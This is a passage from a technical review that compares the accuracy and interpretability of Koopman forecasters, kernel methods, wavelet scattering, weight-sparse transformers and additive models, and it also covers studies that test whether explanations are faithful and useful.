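Measured time series are a harder test than clean simulations. *SKOLR* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) presents a forecaster that divides a series into parallel branches, each of which learns to emphasize certain frequencies. In each branch, a small network encodes the values, a linear recurrence advances the encoded values in time, and another small network decodes them. The paper shows that this recurrence is equivalent to a structured Koopman matrix.

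The SKOLR paper compares its model with deep forecasters and DLinear, whose forecast is a weighted sum of past values, on eight standard datasets. The models predicted 48 to 192 steps ahead, or 24 to 60 for influenza, from a history twice as long as the forecast. The table gives the mean squared error for each dataset, averaged over the four forecast lengths. Koopa is an earlier neural Koopman model, and iTransformer and PatchTST are transformers. The ETT datasets contain measurements from electricity transformers.

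| Dataset | SKOLR | Koopa | iTransformer | PatchTST | DLinear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity use | 0.140 | 0.143 | 0.142 | 0.146 | 0.154 |
| Road traffic | 0.380 | 0.404 | 0.376 | 0.412 | 0.466 |
| Weather | 0.163 | 0.161 | 0.175 | 0.167 | 0.190 |
| ETTm1 | 0.304 | 0.309 | 0.322 | 0.313 | 0.324 |
| ETTm2 | 0.189 | 0.184 | 0.192 | 0.183 | 0.184 |
| ETTh1 | 0.383 | 0.382 | 0.404 | 0.380 | 0.381 |
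| ETTh2 | 0.309 | 0.303 | 0.318 | 0.313 | 0.315 |
| Influenza | 1.69 | 1.73 | 1.88 | 2.03 | 2.68 |

SKOLR had the best average rank, so a model can use a linear step between learned encoders and decoders and still match the accuracy of these transformers. DLinear's result is more relevant to readable models, because a person can plot its weights against the age of each past value. Its error was within 7% of SKOLR's on the four ETT datasets, and slightly lower on two of them. On the other four datasets, its error was higher than SKOLR's by 10% for electricity, 17% for weather, 23% for traffic and 59% for influenza. How much accuracy a fully linear forecast loses, if any, therefore depends on the data.

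Zhang and colleagues took most of the other models' scores from the paper that introduced Koopa. The fixed history length may also have put models that benefit from a longer history at a disadvantage.

Their tests of SKOLR's own parts are better controlled. Weighting all frequencies equally, instead of learning the weights, raised the error in 11 of 12 comparisons, usually by less than 3%. On ETTm1, splitting one linear map of 512 dimensions into 16 separate maps of 32 left accuracy about the same and cut the number of parameters by 85%. Neither the learned weights nor the split reduced accuracy noticeably, unlike the diagonal and banded matrices in Nagdi and colleagues' experiments. But a branch is not a pure frequency component, because a nonlinear encoder creates new frequencies, just as squaring a sine wave doubles its frequency.

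The comparison includes no pretrained forecasters, the time-series counterparts of tabular foundation models, so it may understate the accuracy gap between linear models and the best opaque ones. Making such forecasters larger may not by itself improve their predictions of chaotic systems. *Understanding Latent-Dimension Scaling in Dynamical-System Learning through Spectral Reliability* (Sakata, Miyauchi and Kawahara, 2026) cites a test in which the three largest versions of the pretrained forecaster Chronos did not differ significantly in how long their predictions stayed valid.

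### Accurate forecasts and meaningful eigenfunctions

The difference between forecasting and reading is partly mathematical. The best k-component approximation of the Koopman operator uses its singular functions, which come in pairs, with a function of the present state helping to predict a function of the next state. An eigenfunction must be the same function at both times, which gives it a growth rate or frequency. Jeong, Ryu and colleagues (2025) note in *Efficient Parametric SVD of Koopman Operator for Stochastic Dynamical Systems* that the two kinds of function coincide for stationary processes that look statistically the same forwards and backwards in time. In other systems, the functions that give the best approximation may not have a growth rate or frequency.

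Jeong and colleagues tested prediction and eigenfunction recovery separately. For prediction, they used sequences of handwritten digits that cycle from 0 to 4, with a random image for each digit. For eigenfunctions, they used a simulated particle in random motion, whose true eigenfunctions are known. Their own method did well on both tests. DPNet, an earlier method, produced usable forecasts of the digits, but they could not get it to recover the particle's eigenfunctions. This is only weak evidence against DPNet, since it was trained by researchers proposing a competing method, but forecasts alone would not have revealed the problem.

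Pursuing simple or long-lasting components can also reduce accuracy. Cheng, Yuan and colleagues argue in *Information Shapes Koopman Representation* (2025) that too much emphasis on simplicity can collapse the learned coordinates onto a few dominant components. *Stabilizing Neural Emulation of Spatiotemporal Physical Dynamics through Denoising Koopman Latent Dynamics* (2026) reports that forecasts do not keep improving as the spectrum becomes more coherent, because a model must also capture short-lived changes. Its method corrects the linear forecast with a generative model, which again adds an opaque part.

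Sakata and colleagues provide the best evidence that interpretability and accuracy can support each other. They trained the same Koopman autoencoder in two ways on six chaotic systems. In both, they first trained the encoder and decoder to reconstruct the state. They then adjusted the encoder to minimise one-step prediction error in one version, and the relative residuals of the model's eigenvalues and eigenfunctions in the other. Minimising one-step error does not prevent false components, which can appear even as that error falls.

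The version trained on residuals had the lower median error in multi-step forecasts for every system and every number of coordinates. With the most coordinates, its eigenvalues were concentrated where residuals were small, while some of the other version's were in regions with large residuals. Only the training objective differed, so this is good evidence that checking the spectrum during training need not reduce accuracy and may improve it. The check also makes the rates and frequencies more credible, but the coordinates still come from a neural encoder.

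## Tests against deep networks on images and language

A pixel does not mean the same thing in every case, unlike a column in a table, a position in a protein or yesterday's electricity use. The pixel in row 12 and column 20 may show a cat's ear in one photograph and the sky in the next, and moving the camera slightly changes almost every input while the subject stays the same. Plotting an additive model's curve for each pixel would therefore not explain why a picture shows a cat. A photograph of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 inputs, counting three colours per pixel, so a model with all pairwise interactions would have about 4.7 million surfaces to plot.

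Words, too, are hard to interpret in isolation. "Bank" has more than one meaning, and the words around it determine which applies, while "not" can reverse the meaning of a sentence from several words away. The average effect of the seventh word of a review is not very informative. A readable model of images or text therefore needs to start with meaningful features, while deep networks learn their features.

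### Kernels from infinitely wide networks

A neural network with random weights is a random function. As its layers get wider, the distribution of this function approaches a Gaussian process, whose kernel depends on the network's architecture. Regression with that kernel corresponds to training only the last layer of an infinitely wide network. The neural tangent kernel (NTK) corresponds to training all the layers:

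k(x, x') = average of ⟨∂f(x)/∂θ, ∂f(x')/∂θ⟩

Here f is the network's output, θ stands for all its weights, and the average is over random starting weights. Two images are similar if small changes to the weights would change both outputs in the same way. For the one-weight model f(x) = θx, the derivative is x, so the kernel is xx', which gives ordinary linear regression.

In a network of normal width, these derivatives change during training as the network learns features. Arora, Du and colleagues (2019), in *On Exact Computation with an Infinitely Wide Neural Net*, proved that in a sufficiently wide network the weights move so little that the derivatives stay almost constant. The trained network then makes almost the same predictions as kernel regression with the NTK. Comparing the kernel with an ordinary network of the same architecture therefore tests how much accuracy is lost without feature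 learning.

Most of these tests used CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training and 10,000 test photographs in ten classes. Arora and colleagues computed the NTK of convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters at every position. Their best version also averages over all positions before the output (pooling), so an object's location matters less. With pooling, the kernel must compare every position in one image with every position in the other, about a million comparisons for each pair of images. For a fair comparison, they trained the matching networks without data augmentation (adding altered copies of the training images) or other common aids.

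A year later, *Neural Kernels Without Tangents* (Shankar, Fang and colleagues, 2020) introduced a simpler construction, which builds a kernel by repeating three operations on a table of similarities between positions. Adding similarities over neighbouring positions corresponds to convolution, averaging them over blocks corresponds to pooling, and applying a fixed function to each one corresponds to a network's activation function. Their best kernel copies a ten-layer network called Myrtle10.

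In *Finite Versus Infinite Neural Networks* (2020), Lee, Schoenholz and colleagues varied the training methods systematically. Kernels beat the corresponding fully connected networks, which have no convolutions, but did worse than convolutional networks with pooling. In *Kernel Regression with Infinite-Width Neural Networks on Millions of Examples* (2023), Adlam, Lee and colleagues spread the computation over many graphics processors to use 20 times as many training images, most of them altered copies. The table gives test accuracy on CIFAR-10.

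| Kernel | Augmentation of the kernel's data | Kernel | Network of the same type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arora and colleagues, 11 layers | None | 77.4% | 82.9% |
| Shankar and colleagues, 10 layers | Mirror images | 89.8% | 93.4% |
| Lee and colleagues, 8 layers | Random changes | 84.8% | 86.7% |
| Adlam and colleagues, 10 layers | 20 times the images | 91.2% | 96.0% |

The network in the last row comes from Shankar and colleagues, who used somewhat different augmentation. The kernel's error of 8.8% is more than twice the network's 4.0%.

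The size of the gap depends on how the network is trained. Lee and colleagues' network scored 84.4% with a small learning rate and no penalty on its weights, slightly below the kernel. A larger learning rate and a penalty raised its score to 86.7%. These changes also make a wide network stop behaving like its kernel, so the result fits the view that feature learning gives networks their advantage. Augmentation widens the gap for a more practical reason. It adds little computation for a network, but using 20 times as many images gives a kernel method 400 times as many pairs to compare.

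Architecture matters as much for kernels as for networks. Shankar and colleagues' plain Gaussian kernel on the pixels scored 57.4%, more than 30 points below their best kernel. Yet on 90 small tabular datasets, a well-tuned Gaussian kernel did about as well as the NTK of a fully connected network (83.4% and 83.2%). The large gain on images therefore seems to come from convolution and pooling rather than from the link to infinite networks. Many layers may not be essential. *Approximation and Learning with Deep Convolutional Models* (2021) reports that convolutional kernels with two or three layers reached accuracy comparable to the ten-layer kernel's.

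Preparing the images matters more for kernels than for networks. Shankar and colleagues normally whitened the images first, which removes correlations between pixels. Without whitening, a five-layer kernel lost eight points of accuracy and the corresponding network lost two. The researchers also chose one setting by its accuracy on the test images, which may have raised the kernel's scores by a few tenths of a point.

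None of these kernels is easy to read. With ten classes and 50,000 training images, the formula has 500,000 coefficients, and each similarity summarises about a million comparisons between positions. A user can list the training images that the kernel scores as most similar, but can't tell from the score whether the animal or the grass behind it matched. The experiments are good evidence of how accurate a model can be without feature learning, but they don't measure the accuracy of a model that a person can read.

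### The present gap

Kernels that learn their own similarities have come closer to networks in accuracy since 2023. A deep kernel machine has layers like a network's, but each layer holds a matrix of similarities instead of features. Training adjusts these matrices to predict the labels, with a penalty for moving away from the values the fixed kernel would give. The size of the penalty controls how much the model learns its own representation, and a very large penalty would bring back the fixed kernel.

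*Convolutional Deep Kernel Machines* (2023) reported 92.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with this method. Milsom, Anson and Aitchison (2024), in *Stochastic Kernel Regularisation Improves Generalisation in Deep Kernel Machines*, raised this to 94.5%, mainly by adding random noise to the similarity matrices during training and training for longer. They put the accuracy of standard residual networks, a common type of convolutional network, at about 95%.

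That leaves a gap of half a point, but only against networks of a similar kind. In 2020, the Myrtle10 network had already reached 96.0%, and the first vision transformers, pretrained on far larger image collections, passed 99%. CIFAR-10 is also an easy test by current standards. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the 2023 deep kernel machine scored 72%, and it was too slow for the high-resolution photographs of ImageNet. Adlam and colleagues calculated that, with a pooled kernel, comparing two images at the usual ImageNet resolution takes 2,401 times as much computation as comparing two CIFAR-10 images. They scored 44.7% on Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version with 200 classes. Two networks in another paper, also without augmentation, scored 43.1% and 45.4%.

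The recursive feature machine (RFM) learns the important directions in its inputs. *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026) found it competitive with LeNet, an early convolutional network, on simple datasets of small images. But feature learning did not always make the kernel more robust to deliberately altered images. Kernel ridge regression without it was more robust on two sets of handwritten characters.

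Deep kernel machines have become more accurate but no easier to interpret. Their similarity matrices show which images the model represents as similar at each layer, but not what those images have in common.

### Wavelet scattering

Wavelet scattering avoids learning features by computing them with a fixed formula. Each wavelet responds to a particular scale and, in images, a particular orientation. The transform works as follows:

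1. Apply a wavelet at every position. The response swings between positive and negative values, so its average is close to zero.
2. Take the absolute value of the response. Its average now measures how strong the pattern is.
3. Averaging loses the way the strength varies from place to place, so apply a second wavelet to the absolute values, take the absolute value again, and average.

Suppose a recording contains a 440 Hz tone that gets louder and softer five times a second. The first-order coefficient for 440 Hz gives the tone's strength. The second-order coefficient for 440 Hz followed by 5 Hz shows how strongly the loudness pulses. Starting the recording a few milliseconds later changes neither coefficient much.

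The coefficients are far more meaningful than pixels. A linear classifier that uses them applies each weight to a quantity with a fixed definition, so the model is interpretable by construction. But with eight scales and eight orientations, each region of an image has 64 first-order coefficients and 1,792 second-order ones, even if the second wavelet is always coarser than the first.

Scattering does best when the average statistics of a signal are enough to classify it. Kiruluta and colleagues report 98.6% accuracy on CUReT, a collection of photographs of materials, with scattering and a linear support vector machine. A texture such as cork or linen looks much the same all over, so averaging loses little information. Fixed filters also do well on handwritten digits. Shankar and colleagues combined a Gaussian kernel with Gabor filters, which resemble wavelets, and scored 99.4%, compared with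 98.8% for the kernel on raw pixels and 99.5% for a convolutional network.

Recognising objects is harder because the arrangement of the parts matters. Thiry, Belilovsky and colleagues (2021), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Patches in Deep Convolutional Kernels Methods*, found that convolutional kernel methods needed features taken from the data to do well. Their own method compared each part of an image with a dictionary of small patches from the training images and applied a linear classifier to the results. On CIFAR-10, it was about as accurate as more elaborate kernel methods, which had reached 87% to 90%. On ImageNet, it beat every existing method that did not learn its representation. A person can also look at the patches, though a dictionary may contain thousands.

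### Broad claims with few baselines

Kiruluta and colleagues make a much wider claim than these results support. They say models built in Hilbert spaces are competitive on standard benchmarks, with fewer parameters and better interpretability. Their evidence comes from three separate kinds of model (scattering, Koopman forecasting and a spectral vision-language model), not from the single pipeline they propose.

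The texture result includes an accuracy figure but no neural network score for comparison. According to the text, scattering approaches the accuracy of convolutional networks. The summary table instead lists it as comparable, and as better when data are scarce, but gives no result for small datasets. For speech, the table lists accuracy only as competitive.

The Koopman results have no figures either. They include the claim that Koopman models are more stable than recurrent networks on the Duffing and Lorenz systems. In a controlled comparison, Nagdi and colleagues found no such advantage for a plain Koopman autoencoder on the Duffing system.

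The third model, SDict-VLM, writes captions for photographs and is the only one tested on language. It replaces attention, the operation that combines information from different words or image patches, with a sum of learned frequency patterns. Kiruluta and colleagues report its scores on three measures of caption quality, including 127.5 on CIDEr, which compares a caption with ones that people wrote. They say it closes more than 85% of the gap to BLIP-2, a standard vision-language model, with 60% fewer parameters. But they don't give BLIP-2's score or the baseline score from which the gap is measured, so readers cannot check the percentage. The table's row for answering questions about images is labeled "inferred" and has no score.

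A frequency pattern may not mean anything to a reader of the captions. In a sound recording, a frequency is a pitch, but in a list of learned word representations it describes how hidden quantities vary from one word to the next, and those quantities may have no plain meaning. The scores suggest that a model can work without attention, but they are weak evidence for general claims about accuracy and don't measure whether people understand the model.

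### Kernel layers inside deep networks

If learned features are necessary, a model can still use a readable kernel on top of them. In *Differentiable Kernel Ridge Regression for Deep Learning Pipelines*, Mercier and Santin (2026) built a kernel layer that can replace or supplement parts of a network. For each new case, the layer finds the 100 training examples with the most similar features and fits a kernel regression to those examples alone. The fit requires a small calculation for each prediction but no training in advance.

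Researchers tested the kernel on CIFAR-10, using fixed features from a ResNet-18, a residual network pretrained on ImageNet. They compared it with a linear layer and a small neural network, and report that it matched or exceeded both without training any weights. All three models used the same features and data, so this is good evidence that a kernel can do the final classification step without losing accuracy, although the evidence covers only one image dataset.

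The explanation is a list of 100 images with weights. As in any kernel ridge regression, these weights are not votes. The prediction can jump when a slight change to an image brings in a different neighbour. Mercier and Santin did not study the effect of the number of neighbours in detail. KernelICL lost accuracy on tabular data when limited to five examples, but there is no comparable result here for images.

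Some kernel classifiers do predict by a proper vote among labelled examples. *Learning Kernels by Alignment for Multiclass Bayes Classification* (Haule and Escudero, 2026) trains a network's features so that images of the same class become similar and images of different classes do not. The method then compares a new image with the examples of each class and combines the similarities with Bayes' rule. On CIFAR-10, tissue images and sleep recordings, learning the distance measure as well gave better accuracy than an earlier version with a fixed measure. This shows that a more flexible kernel helps, but both versions are kernel classifiers, so the result gives little evidence about the accuracy gap to a standard network.

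Mercier and Santin also added kernel terms to a small network that learns to land a simulated spacecraft. The combined model reached higher rewards sooner. But the kernel terms added about 8,800 parameters to a network with about 4,900, so the gain could come from the larger size. The original network remained part of the model, so the kernel terms did not make its decisions any easier to interpret.

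### Does vision require opaque models?

Rudin and colleagues argue that neural networks for images can be interpretable. They point to networks that compare parts of a picture with learned prototypes, such as the wing of a particular bird in the training set. A user can see which prototypes matched and how much each match contributed.

As with KernelICL, the last step is explicit, but a network determines what counts as similar. Two patches may match because of their colour, their texture or something in the background, and the formula does not show which. The results on CIFAR-10 suggest that this opaque part is hard to remove without losing accuracy. Fixed kernels, which have no such part, stayed about five points behind a comparable network, and the kernels that nearly closed the gap did so by learning their own representations.

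In 2023, Yu, Buchanan and colleagues introduced CRATE, a vision transformer designed to make the learned part of the model itself explainable. They derived each layer as an approximate step towards improving a measure of how compact and sparse a representation is. One operation in a layer compresses the representations of the image patches, and the next uses sparse coding to describe each one with a few entries from a learned dictionary. On ImageNet, the original CRATE was somewhat less accurate than standard vision transformers of similar size. A 2024 successor, CRATE-α, improved accuracy by changing the sparse-coding step and using larger models and datasets.

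The derivation explains the purpose of each layer, an explanation that standard transformers lack. In Lipton's terms, this is mostly algorithmic transparency. The derivation does not explain what each dictionary entry represents, so finding out whether an entry responds to fur or to wheels still requires looking at examples.

The evidence therefore supports Rudin and colleagues' claim well if an interpretable model only needs an explicit last step, but much less well if a person must be able to follow the model from the pixels to the answer. On ordinary photographs, none of the kernel or spectral models above is both transparent in that second sense and as accurate as the best networks.

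### Weight-sparse language models

Language models have no direct counterpart to the image experiments with fixed kernels. The closest controlled test of a readable structure is an OpenAI study, *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, in which Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on Python code and simplified the networks' own connections by forcing most weights to be zero. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix, and they kept fewer as training went on. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

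A neuron in an ordinary transformer is connected to thousands of others and often takes part in many unrelated tasks. Limiting each neuron to a few connections may allow a person to trace a calculation from input to output.

Gao and colleagues measured readability with 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two ways of continuing a program. For each task, they looked for a circuit, the smallest part of the model that could still do the task. They fixed all components outside the circuit at their average values and required a loss of 0.15, equivalent to giving the right answer a probability of about 86%. Circuits in sparse models had about one sixteenth as many connections as those in dense models with the same overall loss on Python code.

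One circuit determines whether text closes with a single or a double quotation mark. An early neuron detects that a quotation mark has opened, and another responds positively to double marks and negatively to single ones. Later, an attention head finds the opening mark and copies its type to the end of the text. The circuit has 12 components and nine connections. Its main components have 41 connections to the rest of the network, few enough for a person to check.

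A second circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It detects opening brackets, averages the result over all the preceding text and checks whether the average is above a threshold. If two opening brackets appear among 10 symbols, the average is 0.2, but among 100 symbols it is 0.02, so this explanation predicts that the model will fail on long nested lists. Gao and colleagues found that it did, even with the whole network active. Dense models of similar ability made the same mistake.

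The main drawback of sparse models is that they need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run. The finding that their circuits are smaller therefore comes from comparing models with equal accuracy but very unequal computation. If the total number of weights stays the same, setting more of them to zero makes the model worse at predicting code. Making the model wider while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed improves both accuracy and interpretability, but Gao and colleagues could not keep the models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They do not expect sparse models to match the ability of the leading models, and suggest building a series of sparse models up to the level of GPT-3, a model from 2020.

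A July 2026 follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, examined single weights instead of circuits. It found that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights could be explained individually, far more than in dense models. This strengthens the case that sparsity makes a network easier to interpret. But the models tested included Gao and colleagues' coding transformer and others trained on simple stories, so the study does not show that the approach works at a larger scale.

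These interpretations come only partly from the model's construction. Training removes connections from the network, so a reader can ignore them without approximation. But finding the circuit for a task and deciding that a neuron detects quotation marks are both post hoc steps. Gao and colleagues spent about one researcher-day on each of three circuits, which they chose because the tasks looked simple. Some components also behaved differently on other Python code, so a label that fits one task may not describe everything a neuron does.

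### Kernel probes of language models

An option that takes less compute is to leave an existing large model unchanged and train a probe, a small model that predicts some property from the large model's internal activations, such as whether a sentence is in the past tense. If the probe is a kernel model, researchers can list the sentences whose activations are most similar to those of a given sentence, or use an RFM to find the directions in the activations that matter most for the prediction.

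The probe may be interpretable by construction, but it is a post hoc explanation of the language model. The language model produces the same text with or without the probe, and the probe does not shorten the model's own formula. An exact reading of the probe shows how the probe makes its predictions.

An accurate probe shows that the activations contain the information, but the language model may not use it. This is a particular concern with flexible probes. Suppose one activation shows whether the subject of a sentence is plural and another whether the verb is. A kernel probe on these two activations can learn to predict whether subject and verb agree, because it can model the interaction between the activations, which a linear probe can't. The kernel probe's success would not show that the language model ever compares subject and verb, since the probe could be making the comparison itself.

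Mercier and Santin fitted kernel probes at several depths of two image networks, a convolutional network and a vision transformer. Probes on intermediate layers usually predicted better than probes on the last layer. But the transformer's output layer takes input only from the last layer, so the most accurate probe may not be the best guide to how the network reaches its answer.

Changing the activations is a more direct test. Gao and colleagues did this by training a sparse model alongside a dense one, with linear maps to translate between their activations. In the sparse model, they found a component that represents the type of quotation mark and changed it from double to single. They translated the change into the dense model's activations, and the dense model became much more likely to close the text with a single mark. A second test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had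 a weaker effect. One can test a direction found by a kernel probe the same way, by changing the activations along it and checking whether the language model's output changes as expected.

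## Studies of the explanations: are they right, and can people use them?

When a model is interpretable by construction, its formula is the explanation, so there is no need to test whether the explanation matches the model. For a language model, changing the activations can test this. Being interpretable by construction does not guarantee that the formula matches the world or, separately, that it helps a person.

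In *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?*, Chang, Tan and colleagues (2020) fitted several additive models to records of defendants in Broward County, Florida, to predict who would reoffend. One was a sparse variant of the explainable boosting machine (EBM), which always adds a tree for the input that reduces the error most. Its curves show almost no effect of race. An additive spline model, whose curves are smoothly joined polynomials, shows a strong effect. The two models predict about equally well, with AUCs of 0.745 and 0.743. Both sets of curves show exactly what their models compute, but a reader looking for racial bias in the data would draw opposite conclusions from them. The sparse model may have absorbed the effect of race into correlated inputs, where a reader would not notice it.

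### Tests with a known answer

To check whether a model's explanation is right, researchers need data whose true structure they know. Chang and colleagues kept the inputs of six real datasets and replaced the labels with ones generated by a fitted additive model, so the true curves were known. They did this with five kinds of generating model and measured how far each method's curves were from the true ones. The table gives each method's worst score across the five generating models, averaged over the datasets. Scores are scaled so that the best method on a dataset gets 100 and the worst gets 0.

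| Method | Average AUC on ten real datasets | Worst-case recovery of the curves |
|---|---|---|
| FLAM (curves made of flat steps) | 0.864 | 53.8 |
| XGBoost with one input per tree | 0.866 | 52.2 |
| EBM without interactions | 0.866 | 38.1 |
| Splines | 0.865 | 35.1 |
| Sparse EBM | 0.862 | 22.8 |
| Logistic regression | 0.853 | 20.3 |

The top four methods were almost equally accurate but differed widely in how well they recovered the true curves. Methods did better when the labels came from a model of their own kind. The tree methods showed a jump in risk at a blood pressure of 225 even when the true curve was smooth, and the splines smoothed over real jumps.

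The spline result matters most for kernel models, because additive kernels usually penalise roughness in a similar way. In intensive-care data, someone had replaced missing values of an oxygen measure with the average, 332. Doctors rarely take this measurement in healthier patients, so the recorded risk drops sharply at exactly 332. EBM showed the drop, but the spline model missed it and underestimated the risk of other patients with nearby values. A Gaussian kernel with a long length-scale would probably do the same. An analyst could choose a rougher kernel, but would first have to suspect a jump.

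Kernel methods have had mixed results at recovering known structure that researchers built into the data. The orthogonal additive kernel recovered the curves of Lu and colleagues' test function, but one of Soto-Larrosa and colleagues' classifiers learned an interaction even though the labels came from an additive formula, which has no interactions.

*How do features act in an individual prediction?* (2026) separates errors in the model from errors in the explanation. It first applies explanation methods to the true function, so any error must come from the explanation. It then applies them to random forests, boosted trees and neural networks fitted to noisy samples. These models add their own errors, including interactions that the true function does not have. Interpretability by construction removes errors in the explanation, but the model can still differ from the true function.

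Recovery tests also take for granted that the planted effect is what a reader wants to know. *Beyond Additive Decompositions* (2026) gives a case where this fails:

y = x₁²x₂(1 + x₃) + noise

The inputs are independent and normal, and x₃ has mean −1. The mean of 1 + x₃ is therefore zero, so averaging over x₃ cancels the effect of x₁. The correct main effect of x₁ is a flat line, and all the models fitted in the paper produced nearly flat ones. Yet with the paper's settings, terms that involve x₁ account for two thirds of the variance of the noise-free function. An additive kernel model could pass a recovery test here with a curve that makes x₁ look unimportant.

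Most such tests also use a few inputs, all observed, so they cannot show what a curve means when an important cause is missing from the data, as in Wahba's study of diabetic eye disease.

### Resampled data and correlated inputs

A reading's stability is easier to test than its correctness. Chang and colleagues trained each method repeatedly on random halves of the training data. XGBoost with one input per tree had the lowest bias, meaning its average prediction over many samples was closest to the labels, but its predictions varied considerably from sample to sample. Splines and EBM varied less and had somewhat more bias. Stable curves are not necessarily correct, because a smooth model can miss the same jump every time.

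Correlated inputs make the curves unstable but barely affect accuracy. Zhang, Martinelli and John (2025), in *Challenges in interpretability of additive models*, fitted neural additive models to artificial data in which the label depends directly on x₁, x₅ and x₆, while x₅ is almost equal to x₃². The test error was 0.528 with the correct three inputs and 0.539 with x₃ in place of x₅, and the standard deviation between runs was about 0.01. A scientist who selected the model by its error could easily report the wrong input. Zhang and colleagues suggest showing experts several models from the Rashomon set instead of one.

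They also tested a penalty on the correlation between curves, which another team had proposed to make models interpretable. The curves became less correlated but still depended on each other nonlinearly. They extend their criticism to the orthogonal additive kernel, whose constraints determine the constants but don't resolve the ambiguity from correlated inputs. They question its uncertainty bands too, because the method fits the Gaussian process after strongly transforming the inputs.

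Correlation can also shrink an interaction, as it did in the earlier example x₁ + x₁x₂. *InstaSHAP* (2025) uses the same formula, f = x + xy, with standard normal inputs and finds a much larger effect. When x and y are independent, the interaction accounts for half the variance. In the generalized functional ANOVA, its share falls to 20% at a correlation of 0.5 and to less than 1% at 0.9, because when x and y are nearly equal, xy is nearly x², which a curve for one input can represent. A reader of the decomposition at 0.9 would conclude that the inputs hardly interact, even though the formula is the same.

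Other measures can make every input look unimportant. *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory* (2024) examines a linear model of four inputs with correlations of 0.9. If a measure counts only what each input adds once the other three are known, it is close to zero for all four.

### Predicting from the explanation alone

If an explanation describes how a model uses its inputs, we should be able to make predictions from it. Selbæk and Hammer (2026) built a test on this idea in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*. They turn an explanation into one curve per input, find each curve's value for a new case, and add these values to a constant. If the constant is 0.30 and the curves for age and blood pressure give 0.10 and −0.04, the rebuilt prediction is 0.36. They fit only the constant, so the result measures the explanation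 rather than the skill of a second model.

Selbæk and Hammer tested four post hoc methods. A partial dependence plot (PDP) sets an input to the same value in every case and averages the model's predictions. Accumulated local effects (ALE) add up small changes in the prediction as the input moves through narrow intervals, using only the cases in each interval. SHAP and LIME give a number for each input of each case. Selbæk and Hammer average these numbers within 20 ranges of the input to obtain a curve.

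When the inputs are independent, the sum of the partial dependence plot (PDP) curves is provably the best additive approximation of the model. Once centred, these curves are the main effects of the functional ANOVA, so the variance they leave out is exactly the variance of the interactions.

The experiments covered 13 real datasets and nine synthetic designs. The black boxes were random forests, boosted trees, neural networks and support vector machines with a Gaussian kernel, all tuned. In the table, R² measures how well the curves reproduce the black box's predictions on held-out cases. AUC, which applies only to the eight classification datasets, measures how well each predictor ranks the actual outcomes.

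| Predictor | R² against the black box | AUC on the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Black box, average of four kinds | – | 0.917 |
| Additive spline model fitted to the data | – | 0.900 |
| SHAP curves | 0.80 | 0.895 |
| PDP curves | 0.70 | 0.890 |
| Linear model fitted to the data | – | 0.883 |
| ALE curves | 0.71 | 0.870 |
| LIME curves | 0.54 | 0.845 |

The SHAP curves alone therefore come within 0.022 of the black box's AUC and within 0.005 of the additive model's. When Selbæk and Hammer shuffled the values within each curve, R² became negative for all four methods, so the scores depend on what the curves contain.

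SHAP's lead over PDP comes from correlated inputs. PDP had a higher R² than SHAP on all five synthetic designs with independent inputs, by an average of 0.005. SHAP had the higher R² on 12 of the 13 real datasets, by an average of 0.096.

The support vector machine, the only kernel model in the study, was treated as a black box, and PDP sometimes explained it poorly. With inputs correlated at 0.85, the PDP curves reproduced the tree models with an R² of about 0.9 but the support vector machine with only 0.62. Selbæk and Hammer suggest, but did not test, that this is because PDP evaluates the model at combinations of inputs that rarely occur, where smooth models extrapolate. They also excluded one real dataset because the PDP curves for its support vector machine were so poor that they dominated the averages. A Gaussian kernel model has no curves of its own, and those from PDP may be unreliable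 when the inputs are strongly correlated.

The same study tested measures of explanation quality by damaging explanations with noise or shuffling, then checking whether each measure rated the intact version better. The R² measure did so 97% of the time, and faithfulness correlation, an established measure, did so 98% of the time. Two measures that give better ratings to explanations concentrated on a few inputs rated the intact version better only 32% and 35% of the time. Concentrating on a few inputs makes an explanation easier to read, but it is not evidence that the explanation is correct.

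### A black box with explanations, or an additive model?

Selbæk and Hammer think their results are evidence against Rudin's advice to avoid black boxes in important decisions. On their datasets, the additive model's AUC was 0.017 lower than the black box's. A user who keeps the black box and reads its SHAP curves avoids that loss and, judging by the AUC of the curves, learns almost as much about the task as they would from the additive model. They add that the explanations are provably the best possible additive ones when inputs are independent, and that analysts can measure the departure from this ideal.

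They estimate that that departure lowers R² by 1% to 2% for typical tabular data, based on synthetic designs with a correlation of about 0.3. On their real datasets, giving each PDP curve a fitted coefficient raised R² from 0.702 to 0.805, a gain of about 15%, so the departure there seems to be much larger.

Advocates of interpretable models can reply that Rudin's objection to post hoc explanations still applies, since an R² of 0.80 leaves a fifth of the variance in the black box's predictions unexplained. The black box is more accurate than the additive model largely because it uses interactions. The curves leave these out, so they are least informative where the black box outperforms the additive model. With the additive model, the user gives up 0.017 of AUC and can see everything that determines a prediction. Garouani and colleagues also object that someone can manipulate inputs to make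 a post hoc explanation misleading, and that an explanation that reveals a fault does not show a developer how to correct the model. In an additive model, a developer can correct the predictions by correcting the faulty curve.

I don't see how to settle this from AUC alone, and Selbæk and Hammer agree that a fidelity score does not show whether people can audit or contest a decision.

The 0.017 difference is also not a general estimate of the accuracy lost by making a model readable. The additive model had no pairwise interactions, and adding them recovered most of the loss in Cheon and colleagues' regression tests. But the black-box score averages four kinds of model, and the best one on each dataset would have scored higher. On Chang and colleagues' ten classification datasets, EBM without interactions and boosted trees of depth three had the same average AUC, 0.866.

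### Why a plausible story is weak evidence

Many papers support an explanation by noting that it agrees with what experts already know. Zhou, Huang and Li (2026), in *Position*, examined this practice in genomics. They used a language model to extract information from 3,575 papers published between 2010 and 2025, and its results agreed with a manual check of 100 papers 98% of the time. They found that 86% of the papers used only one explanation method, nearly half relied on visual inspection, and only 2.81% tested an explanation in the laboratory. Most reported one to three successes and did not say how many other cases they had examined.

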